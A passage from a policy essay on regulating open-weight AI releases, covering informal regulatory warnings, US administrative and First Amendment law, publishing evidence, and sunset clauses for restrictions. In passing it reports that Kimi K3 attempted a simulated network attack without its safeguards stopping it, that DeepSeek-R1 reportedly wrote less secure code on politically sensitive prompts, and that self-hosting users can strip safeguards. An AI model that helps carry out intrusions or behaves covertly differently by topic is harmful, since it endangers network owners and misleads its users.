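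However, open-weight developers are not a public-interest group in the usual sense, because they profit from loose thresholds just as closed developers can profit from strict ones. Nvidia or Meta could easily pay for a friendly candidate's campaign, so candidates should have to disclose their funding, and large companies should have no vote. A safety group should hold a second seat with the same rights, so that somebody has a reason to object when a threshold is too lenient.

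Confidentiality is a harder problem. A representative from a rival company could learn trade secrets, and a list of the tasks a model performed well could help an attacker. The representative would need a security clearance and a ban on product work during the term and for some time afterwards. They should not have access to a competitor's weights or to working attack code, because neither is needed to judge whether a threshold is fair.

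An incumbent could also misuse the right to sue. It might quietly fund a safety group to challenge every open release, and months of litigation could harm a startup as much as a ban. Judges should therefore require specific evidence of danger, such as a failed test or a capability that the testers missed, before suspending a release that the regulator has cleared. They would have to rule within days, because a court cannot recall weights once they are published.

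## What should the regulator have to justify in public?

A judge or an elected representative can challenge a restriction effectively only if the regulator has given reasons for it. The regulator should have to publish reasons for its official warnings as well as its formal rules, because an open-weight developer can lose its customers over a warning that forbids nothing.

### The argument over Dean Ball's post

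Days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, posted a list of observations about the model. In June he had told a reporter that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team, Strategic Futures, and shape the company's policy on frontier models (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

*On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the post in which Ball guessed that the administration would eventually decide to create regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models. It would not need a ban, because it could tell every agency to "issue soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Ball's example was a Federal Reserve bulletin saying that Chinese models might contain backdoors, and he added that it "needn't be that well justified". Banks and other regulated companies would then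 avoid the models. He thought officials would probably not want to scare the large cloud companies, because startups would then just turn to less reputable hosts.

David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, questioned whether Dean Ball was advocating regulatory capture to benefit his new employer, OpenAI. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that Ball then denied recommending poorly justified warnings of this kind.

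Ball's account of his own post is plausible. In June he had complained that about 15 people were improvising AI governance and bypassing the civilian standards bodies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). OpenAI's Greg Brockman also took a different tone, telling journalists on July 23 that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). But The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* points out that OpenAI depends on a closed business model, so it would gain if the prediction came true. Even thezvi, who defends Ball, calls the prediction a subtle hint about how the White House could do it.

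Ball also told Sacks that something similar had already happened when several departments, NASA and Congress blocked their employees from using Chinese AI. He wrote that their poorly justified claims of danger had sent a message to regulated companies. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, replied that Congress had passed a law restricting some uses of DeepSeek's models, with waivers, through a democratic process. That is a good defence of the DeepSeek law, since anyone can read it and see which models it covers, but it does not justify an agency's decision to block other models without giving evidence.

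Officials had considered warnings before Ball wrote about them. Axios reports that in 2025 the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office discussed an advisory on Chinese AI laboratories, but colleagues wary of regulation stopped it. After Kimi K3's launch, officials floated warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, according to Just Security.

### How a warning moves customers

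Suppose a bank would save $2 million a year by running an open-weight model instead of buying access to a closed one. Its lawyers see a 1% chance each year that examiners will make it replace the model, at a cost of $50 million. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, so the bank uses the open model. Then a vague bulletin about backdoors makes the lawyers raise their estimate to 5%. The expected cost rises to $2.5 million a year, and the bank buys access to the closed model, whether or not a backdoor exists.

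A specific warning would leave the bank with more choices. Just Security reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A bank can test for that, or use the model only for tasks other than coding. If the bank is told only that there "may be" backdoors, it can do little except stop using the model.

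Bank supervisors can give such statements force without making a rule. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The framework has sixteen components, including one on vendors. It describes its considerations as illustrative and leaves much to the examiners' judgement. If the OCC added a sentence about doubtful models, compliance officers at every bank it supervises would probably read it as an instruction.

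Nobody seems to have measured how many customers open-weight developers have lost because of official warnings. Any losses were too small to stop their overall growth in the first half of 2026. Fortune (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that, among businesses that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-source and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Regulated companies could still have left these platforms while the overall share rose.

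One government action may have helped the Chinese developers. US companies' use of Chinese models surged in June, when Anthropic suspended Fable and Mythos because of government restrictions, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. High prices for closed models also contributed. But restricting one type of model can send customers to the other, so the regulator should have to estimate this effect before imposing a restriction.

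### What US law requires of a binding rule

A federal agency that wants to bind companies usually has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It must publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and explain its final rule. A company harmed by the rule can ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary.

Judges look for a reasoned connection between the evidence and the decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against a regulator that had dropped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The regulator had concluded that automatic belts might do little good, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone. By the same reasoning, a regulator that stopped a developer from publishing weights might have to explain why a staged release to security researchers would not be enough.

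The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires an agency to analyse how a proposed rule would affect small firms and to describe less burdensome alternatives, unless it certifies that the rule will not seriously affect a substantial number of those firms. This would force a regulator to consider the cost of a $3 million hazard test to a startup. But the agency does not have to choose the least burdensome alternative, or work out whether the startup's customers would move to OpenAI or Google. Neither Act generally requires an agency to disclose its private meetings with companies about a proposed rule.

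### How agencies can avoid these duties

Agencies do not have to invite comments on general policy statements or interpretations of existing rules, the forms in which they issue most guidance. Military and foreign-affairs functions are also exempt. An agency that does not have to propose a rule publicly usually does not have to analyse its effect on small firms either. Courts often decline to review guidance because it has no direct legal consequences, even when its commercial consequences are severe.

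The exemption for national security is wider. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 frees most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and court review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. That helps explain how the Commerce Department could take Fable off the market with a letter instead of a public rule.

Voluntary schemes avoid the usual duties because they impose no obligation that a company could challenge, and the White House has been able to keep its August framework secret. But voluntary standards can later become compulsory. Just Security gives the example of a federal guide to protecting sensitive information, which defence contractors later had to follow as a condition of their contracts. If AI testing standards also become compulsory, the companies that helped write them will have had years to prepare.

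*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) compares the vague regulatory risk that Ball predicted with a complaint about dumping, the sale of foreign goods at unfairly low prices. An American company that openly seeks protection through such a complaint needs evidence of underpricing and of injury to its industry. An official warning could give it similar protection without proof of either.

Stout also argues that a formal ban on a published model could fail in court. Freely published software generally falls outside export controls, and the main statute on economic emergencies exempts informational materials. Judges relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. If Stout is right, officials who want to discourage open-weight models have a legal reason to prefer warnings to bans. They would have another reason if they had to justify only formal rules in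 public.

### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment could require the government to justify a restriction even where these statutes do not, but how much justification it requires depends partly on whether publishing weights counts as speech.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that distributing weights is generally not protected speech. People use source code to express ideas to one another, but weights function mainly as instructions for a machine, and nobody reads them to learn a programmer's opinions.

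Others argue that a language model is made from expression and produces more of it. An essay in Lawfare calls such models "pure speech" and argues that restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. The essay accepts that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems, but would have to be precise about what they were regulating.

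Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between these two. It predicts that courts will treat limits on hazardous models more leniently, often under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Salib similarly argues that an AI system's answers are not the protected speech of its developer or its user, but that the First Amendment still gives some protection to tools that people use for speaking and listening.

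Rozenshtein's distinction is persuasive for most users, who run the weights without examining them, but less so for researchers, who study weights to learn how a model works and publish altered versions to demonstrate their findings. Courts could uphold a restriction even if they decide that weights are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did.

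The regulator should prepare the same kind of record whether courts apply strict or intermediate scrutiny. Under either standard, judges would consider how serious the harm is, whether the restriction would reduce it and what alternatives the regulator considered. A restriction on a model no more dangerous than one already public would be hard to defend under both, because it would achieve very little.

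The First Amendment also limits informal pressure from regulators. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim against a New York financial regulator. The regulator had sent letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with gun groups. She had also allegedly offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with the association. The Court said officials may criticise a group's views but may not coerce others into punishing the group for those views. An agency bulletin that only expressed doubts about a model would probably be lawful, so developers would need a statute to make the agency produce its evidence.

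### Safeguards for a licence

Courts are particularly suspicious of licences for speech because the official who grants them can suppress speech before the public sees it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required a state board's approval for every film. An exhibitor who disagreed with the board had to go to court and persuade the judges that the film was protected, with no assurance of a quick decision.

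Vagle wants any licence for weights to include First Amendment protections. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, list four that a licence for AI models would need if the First Amendment applied: clear standards for approval or denial, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

These safeguards also protect competition. Clear standards make it harder for officials to approve a favoured company's model and reject a similar one from its rival. Prompt decisions matter most to a startup with nothing else to sell. Judicial review lets a small developer contest a decision even if it has no connections in the White House. Requiring developers to prove their models safe would favour large companies, which can pay for more studies than startups can.

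The burden of proof is the hardest safeguard to reconcile with safety, because tests of dangerous models can also give uncertain results. In the biological experiment described earlier, the measured uplift was 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval included zero, so a regulator that had to rule out zero at that level would not meet its burden. From the same data, a regulator that started with no view about the size of the effect would estimate a 96% chance that the model gives some help and a 73% chance that it raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points.

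The law could put the burden of proof on the regulator without requiring certainty. It might permit a restriction when the evidence shows that the uplift more likely than not exceeds ten points. The regulator would have to choose that threshold before the test and explain why a ten-point increase was dangerous enough to justify a restriction. It could not restrict a model just because the developer had failed to prove that the uplift was zero, since no experiment of this size could prove that.

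Mark and Scher are more confident that the First Amendment protects research papers. A rule on weights should therefore leave developers free to publish their general methods and results. Otherwise the regulator would have to meet a much higher standard, and small developers would lose one of their main ways of learning from the leaders.

### What the public statement should contain

An adequate statement would cover six matters. The table shows what a regulator might publish if it restricted the startup's code model from the earlier example. All figures are hypothetical.

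| Subject | What the regulator might publish |
|---|---|
| Harm | Criminals could break into hospital networks without expert help |
| Test evidence | After retraining, the model broke into 30 of 50 simulated networks, a success rate of 60% with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74% |
| Comparison with available models | With equal retraining, the best public model broke into eight of the 50. Testers posing as customers got the best closed model on general sale to break into 12 |
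| Effect on competition | The startup would lose about $10 million a year, and three closed developers that sell similar tools would probably gain customers. Sharing the weights with approved security companies would reduce the loss |
| Contacts with companies | Officials met one closed developer twice and the startup once. The closed developer asked for a lower threshold, and its written request is attached |
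| Conditions for lifting | The restriction ends if a public model breaks into at least 25 of the 50 networks, or if new tests show that the original result was wrong |

Governments can already produce much of the first three items quickly. On July 23, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before it published the weights, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in cyber tasks as of June. Kimi K3 never managed to run whatever code it chose, the most severe outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

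The testers also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

A supporter of restricting open weights could use these results to point to the improvement over GLM-5.2, and an opponent could answer that four closed models already on public release had completed the same attack. But the testers had disabled safeguards on the US closed models, so ordinary customers might not get the same help from them. A regulator relying on this assessment would therefore have to explain which models it chose as the baseline and why.

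The assessment supported a warning but was not enough to justify a restriction. UK AISI and CAISI called it preliminary and said their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack. The two bodies also did not describe any attempt to retrain the model, and retraining could have made it more dangerous.

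Officials can also have good evidence and fail to publish it. The State Department's former head of AI diplomacy writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. During such a delay, officials can use the results privately to discourage companies from using the model, while the developer has no chance to answer. The law should set a deadline for publishing test results that applies even if the regulator has not decided whether to act.

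Publishing results for only some developers could give buyers an unfair picture. According to NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, the government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, so buyers could see official reports on those models' weaknesses but no equally thorough reports on American ones. The regulator should publish comparable results for closed models and include findings in a restricted model's favour. CAISI included favourable findings for GLM-5.2, reporting that it seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, while warning that users who host a model themselves can get round its safeguards.

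No assessment of this kind covers competition. The regulator should name the likely winners and losers, estimate the effect on prices, and say whether another measure would achieve the same safety with less benefit to incumbents. Its estimates will often be rough, but a startup could contest a forecast that three closed developers would gain most of its customers, and researchers could check that forecast a year later.

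A public log of contacts between industry and officials would help to settle accusations that now rest on anonymous sources, such as one source's claim to Axios that leading laboratories or their allies suggested a ban on open-source models every three to five months. The log should cover Nvidia, Meta and investors in open-weight startups as well as closed developers, and include calls to White House staff and messages sent through lobbyists. Companies could redact trade secrets but would have to disclose what they asked for.

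The same standard should apply if officials justify a restriction by accusing a developer of theft. The White House's accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable is disputed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable had probably appeared too late to matter, according to Just Security, while thezvi thought distillation from Anthropic's models was clearly part of the explanation. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the model's behaviour alone. Evidence of theft might justify penalising Moonshot, but it would not show that the weights were dangerous.

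A duty to publish reasons needs a penalty for failing to comply. Presidents kept relaxing controls on computer exports even after auditors found their reports to Congress inadequate. A restriction should have no legal force until the regulator publishes its statement, except in an emergency, when the regulator could act at once but would have to publish within 14 days. If it missed the deadline, the restriction would lapse, and an agency that had issued a warning would have to withdraw it and notify everyone who received it.

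The drawback of these duties is that an agency that needed a full statement for every remark might keep quiet about real dangers. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat warned in October that a higher bar for supervisory criticism of banks could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The duties should therefore apply only to warnings about a named model, developer or country of origin, or about open weights as a class, and leave examiners free to criticise a particular bank's poor security.

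### If the evidence could help attackers

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish in full. A terrorist could learn from a detailed report on a biological test which steps novices find hardest and how a model helped with them. Criminals could use working attack code before anyone had fixed the software it targets. Even a ranking of models could help them choose which one to download.

The danger of publishing findings about a model's abilities depends on whether attackers can get the model. If a regulator is holding back the weights, a report that the model is good at breaking into networks gives outsiders little practical help because they do not have it. Ranking public models by this ability is riskier, although criminals can often learn the same thing from published benchmarks or by trying the models themselves.

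A public summary can usually omit the dangerous parts. UK AISI and CAISI published scores, sample sizes and comparisons for Kimi K3 without publishing the attacks. For a biological test, the regulator could describe the general type of harm and report how often novices succeeded with and without the model, but leave out the steps. It could publish details of software flaws once the vendors had fixed them.

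A government can defend a national-security measure with public evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The Court based its decision on the public record and did not rely on the classified evidence the government had filed.

A summary can still mislead if officials choose what to leave out. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. While the case was pending, a researcher for the defence found reports with related weapons data on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Officials may honestly believe something is secret when it is not, and people outside the government are sometimes better at finding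 the mistake.

Outside reviewers with security clearances could reduce this risk. Two or three scientists with no stake in the market could see the full evidence and state publicly whether the summary was fair, whether the tests supported the restriction and whether they disagreed with the regulator. But few people have both a clearance and the necessary knowledge of AI, and many of them have worked for leading developers or the agencies they would be reviewing. The regulator should not choose the reviewers by itself. The representatives of open-weight developers and safety groups proposed earlier could each nominate one.

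In some British national-security hearings, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence and argues on behalf of the person who isn't allowed to see it. After seeing the evidence, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person. This would be a serious handicap in a dispute about an AI test, because the developer's engineers may be the only people who can explain that the testers ran the model incorrectly.

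The regulator can avoid much of this problem by showing the developer the complete test results for its own model. The developer already has the weights and could repeat the tests, so hiding the results from it would do little for security. The regulator could withhold intelligence sources and test questions it plans to reuse, and let a cleared advocate examine those. It should still give the developer enough detail to reproduce the dangerous behaviour, so that the developer can contest the finding and try to fix the model.

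## Do expiry dates keep temporary restrictions temporary?

Expiry dates do not reliably keep temporary restrictions temporary. Legislators often renew temporary laws, and companies that profit from a delay look for ways to prolong it. An expiry date works best when the restriction ends unless somebody produces new evidence for it, and when nobody can start a second delay for the same model.

Open-weight developers still need an expiry date. Under a moving threshold, a restricted model can be released only once a similar one is public, which may never happen if every developer obeys the rule.

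### Three kinds of time limit

A sunset clause ends a whole law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A threshold review requires a regulator to reconsider every year or two which models the law covers. A release deadline applies to a single model and lets the developer publish its weights if the reviewer has not objected in time. The effect of each depends mostly on what happens if nobody acts.

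| Time limit | If nobody acts | Who must act to prevent that | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The restriction ends | Lawmakers who want to keep it | Open-weight developers |
| Threshold review, old threshold stays | The same models remain restricted | The regulator, probably under pressure from restricted developers | Closed incumbents |
| Threshold review, old threshold expires | No model is restricted | The regulator | Open-weight developers |
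| Release deadline | The developer may publish | The reviewer | The developer under review |
| Review without a deadline | The weights stay private | The reviewer | The developer's competitors |

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, the computing and size limits would stay in force until the under secretary of commerce raised them. The under secretary would have to decide at least every two years whether to do so, and publish the reasons. A new limit would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule, so a developer that the law had come to cover unnecessarily could wait two and a half years for relief.

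Letting the old threshold expire would be worse, because if the regulator missed one deadline, every dangerous model could be released at once. A safer default would be to raise the threshold automatically to the level of the best model already available to download. Then, even if the regulator did nothing, the rule would neither protect incumbents indefinitely nor permit models much more dangerous than those already available.

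### Why temporary laws attract lobbying

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen set out the main theory in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A permanent law stays in force until opponents win a majority to repeal it. A temporary law is usually easier to pass, but its supporters have to win a second vote to extend it. In the meantime lawmakers learn whether the law works, which is valuable when a risk is new and poorly understood. Sofia Ranchordás makes a similar case in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), and stresses that lawmakers need a serious evaluation before the expiry date, because otherwise they vote again knowing little more than they did the first time.

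An expiry date can also be dangerous because it makes a restriction easier to pass in the first place. Lawmakers may accept a harsh restriction on open weights because it is supposed to last only two years, then find that the companies it protects have become used to the protection.

Each renewal also gives organised interests another chance to lobby. Suppose a restriction brings closed developers $200 million a year in extra profit. A two-year renewal is worth $400 million to them, so a $20 million campaign pays for itself if it raises the chance of renewal by more than five percentage points. A startup that loses $10 million a year to the restriction would save $20 million by blocking the renewal, so it would only break even on a campaign of the same size that was certain to succeed.

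Gersen points out that interest groups should also pay less for a benefit that will soon end. If the renewal lasts six months, the closed developers' stake falls to $100 million, and the same campaign has to raise the chance of renewal by 20 points to break even. Open-weight startups also have rich allies in Nvidia and the cloud companies, which lobbied for open models in July. The startup's weakness in this example may therefore matter less in the current dispute than in a smaller industry.

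A simple formula shows how much the length of each period matters. If each period lasts *L* and lawmakers or regulators renew it with probability *p* every time, the restriction lasts on average

*L* / (1 − *p*).

A three-year restriction with a 90% chance of renewal at each expiry lasts 30 years on average. With the same chance of renewal, a 90-day restriction lasts about two and a half years on average. If the chance falls to 50%, the 90-day restriction lasts an average of 180 days. A short period therefore does much more to keep a restriction temporary if renewal is difficult.

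### How often temporary laws end

US surveillance law has one of the longest records of sunset clauses. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until it let them lapse in March 2020.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it for several years at a time in 2012 and 2018, and for two years in 2024. The renewals gave both those who wanted to limit the surveillance and those who wanted to expand it a chance to change the law. In 2024, Congress tightened the rules for FBI searches of Americans' messages but widened the range of companies that had to cooperate.

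In April 2026, lawmakers who wanted a warrant requirement blocked a longer renewal of the surveillance law, and Congress agreed to a ten-day extension (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026). Another extension moved the expiry date to June 12. A House bill would have moved it again, to July 2 (Congressional Record, 2026), but the law lapsed first. *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (Washington Examiner, 2026) calls this the law's first lapse since 2008 and reports that talks had collapsed over one of President Trump's appointments.

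The surveillance continued after the law lapsed. According to the Brennan Center, a special court approves the programme's scope for a year at a time, and its latest approval, from March 17, remains valid until March 2027. Yahoo challenged an order during a similar gap in 2008 and lost, after which Congress strengthened the provision that keeps existing approvals in force. Companies therefore still have to hand over data for about nine months after the expiry date. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that intelligence officials asked Congress in November to restore the law.

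A sunset clause for release restrictions could fail in the same way. If the law expired but orders against particular models did not, a startup might still have to keep its weights private. The clause should end those orders along with the law.

US states have tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. These laws set dates on which agencies or licensing boards would close unless the legislature renewed them after a review. About a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney. The reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system and has abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and merged roughly 50 others.

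Occupational licences offer a closer comparison with release restrictions, because they can protect established workers from new competitors. In *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. Many states reviewed their licences during that time, and reviewers sometimes recommended ending them, but the licensed workers lobbied to keep them. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again 30 years later.

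The record is poor evidence that an expiry date alone will end a restriction once a well-organised group benefits from it. Frequent renewal does not prove capture, however, since most agencies and some licences probably deserve to survive.

### How drug companies stacked 30-month delays

Under the Hatch-Waxman Act, a 1984 law on generic drugs, incumbents can delay competitors for a fixed period by suing them. A generic company that wants to sell a copy before the original's patents expire has to notify the brand-name company, usually claiming that the patents are invalid or that its copy does not infringe them. If the brand-name company sues within 45 days, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally cannot approve the copy for 30 months, unless a court rules for the generic company sooner. The brand-name company does not have to show that it is likely to win to get this delay.

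The 2002 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration* examined how this worked. The brand-name company had sued the first generic challenger over about three quarters of the 104 drugs covered. Trial courts took just over 25 months on average to decide, so a single 30-month delay was roughly long enough for them to rule. Generic companies won 73% of the disputes that courts resolved.

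However, some companies extended the delay by listing a new patent with the FDA after a generic company had already applied. The generic company then had to respond to that patent too, and a second lawsuit started another 30-month delay. The FDA did not check whether the new patent covered the drug. The FTC found eight drugs with additional delays, which lasted between four and 40 months beyond the first 30. For the antidepressant Paxil, five overlapping delays added up to about 65 months. Courts had ruled on the later patents for four of the eight drugs, and each time they found the patent invalid or not infringed.

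The eight drugs were a small share of the 104, but several were very profitable, so each extra month of delay could be worth far more than the lawsuit cost. The FTC recommended allowing only one automatic delay for each generic application. In 2003 Congress largely adopted this by limiting the delay to patents that the brand-name company had listed before the generic company applied.

The change stopped most stacking, but brand-name companies could still slow their rivals in other ways, for example by petitioning the FDA to examine supposed problems with a generic drug before approving it. In a 2016 study, Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found that the FDA had denied 92% of such petitions in recent years, many of them filed shortly before a patent or another form of protection expired.

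AI companies could copy both tactics. A closed developer could send the regulator a report about biological risk when a rival's open-weight model was about to pass its cyber test, then a second report about chemical weapons two months later. The rival could lose half a year even if both reports proved mistaken.

### Time limits in the AI proposals of 2026

The best-known sunset clause in recent federal AI proposals concerns state laws rather than model weights. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This pre-emption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the sponsors expected the draft to displace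 the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The three-year period was a concession. In 2025 Congress had considered blocking a much wider range of state AI laws, first for ten years and then for five, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). The sponsors probably hoped the shorter period would meet less opposition, as Gersen's theory would predict.

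The federal duties to publish safety plans and hire auditors would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This was a sensible bargain, because states could have enforced their own laws again when the federal ones ended. The first audits would have been due within a year, with more every six months, so Congress would have had about four rounds of reports before deciding whether to renew. But the published summaries of the draft include no requirement that Congress renew the duties and the ban on state laws together. Developers could have lobbied Congress to extend the ban and let the duties lapse.

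Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the bill as the FRONTIER Act, which pre-empted a narrower set of state laws but dropped the time limit. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the pre-emption would permanently restrict states, and would take effect at once although the federal system of private auditors would take years to build. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, pointed out that if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban on state laws could remain in force alone. Trahan's November revision would set a federal minimum instead.

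None of this would directly restrict open weights. The closest thing to a sunset clause for such a restriction is probably in the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. The commerce secretary could suspend the release of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the bill's definition of release includes letting others copy or modify the model. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

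Keeping a model off the market for a year would therefore take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, with four written findings. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which would prevent the simplest form of stacking orders. The secretary would have to cancel an order once the developer met its conditions. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds that no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

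These protections are good but weaker at renewal than at the start. The developer could demand a hearing on the provisional order, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence, but it could not demand one when the secretary renewed a final order. It could ask the secretary to cancel the order, or it could sue, but a court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The bill does not limit the number of renewals. Other agencies might also restrict a model on different grounds, for instance by describing the problem as an export-control matter instead of an imminent catastrophe.

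The White House's voluntary review of closed models limits the government's stage to 30 days, but the June order in the Federal Register sets no limit on how long trusted partners may then have a model to themselves. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026), in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, point out that everyone else may therefore wait more than 30 days, and that a company could lose business if a competitor became a trusted partner first. A 90-day partner stage would bring the total to about four months, which matches the shorter estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

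If officials extended this system to open weights, the partner phase could become a restriction without an end date, while closed developers could still charge their partners for access.

### If the reviewer misses the deadline

A release deadline protects developers from a slow regulator, but it also lets them benefit when the regulator is understaffed. Under OpenAI's proposal, discussed earlier, developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, objected that such a system is weakest when CAISI is most overloaded, and suggested matching CAISI's funding to the number of models it has to test, or allowing a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

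Suppose an agency can test two models a month, the deadline is 60 days, and developers submit six models on the same day. The agency tests four, and the other two developers publish without a test when the deadline passes. This gives a developer whose model might fail the test a reason to submit it when the queue is long. A 30-day extension would give the agency time to test all six.

Deadlines can also cause hasty approvals. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues studied the FDA's deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, a reviewer facing a deadline might also approve an open-weight model too hastily, and nobody could withdraw the model once its weights were public.

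Extensions have their own risks. American merger law lets most large mergers proceed after 30 days if the government does nothing. But officials can ask for more documents, which pauses the deadline until the companies supply them, and companies often agree to wait even longer to avoid a lawsuit. Major investigations commonly take about a year. A startup could run out of money during a similar delay.

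The regulator should therefore be able to extend the deadline proposed earlier for open weights only once, and for a fixed period. That proposal allowed an extension only if a first test had found a dangerous skill, but the regulator should also be able to extend the deadline if the developer had withheld something the testers needed. If the only problem is a backlog, the regulator should bring in extra staff from the pool of private specialists and extend the deadline by no more than 30 days. After that, the developer could publish the weights unless the regulator had found a danger.

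### Terms that would resist extension

A model that fails its test needs a separate time limit. Ninety days would be a reasonable first period. It is long enough to repeat the main tests and shorter than the estimated open-weight lag, so the regulator would usually have to review the model again before a similar one became public.

The restriction should end on its expiry date unless the regulator has already renewed it. A pending appeal, an unfinished report or a competitor's new complaint should not extend it. Otherwise, the people who benefit from the restriction could prolong it by keeping the regulator busy.

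Anyone who wants a renewal should have to supply fresh evidence. Suppose the startup's code model broke into 30 of 50 simulated hospital networks in April, while the best public model broke into eight. By July many real hospitals have installed security updates, and the testers add these to the simulation. The code model now breaks into 12 networks and the best public model into ten, so the April result no longer justifies the restriction. If the July tests instead showed the code model breaking into 28 and the public model into nine, the regulator would have a strong case for another 90 days. A closed developer that argued for renewal could submit its own test results, but the regulator would have to reproduce them.

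The standard for renewal should also rise with time. After the first period and three renewals, which would last almost a year in total, any further renewal should need the agreement of outside reviewers who have seen the evidence and have no stake in the market. This would be better than an absolute limit, because a model that gave real help with a biological weapon might still be dangerous after a year.

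Each model should go through only one waiting period for testing. Testing for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks one after another, at 60 days each, would make the developer wait 240 days. Testing for all four at once would take 60 days, although it would need more staff. The regulator should have to raise every danger it knows about, or could reasonably have tested for, during that period. This resembles the 2003 change to drug law, which tied the delay to patents the company had listed before its rival applied. The regulator could still issue an emergency order before publication if there were real evidence of a new danger, but not on the basis of a competitor's new theory.

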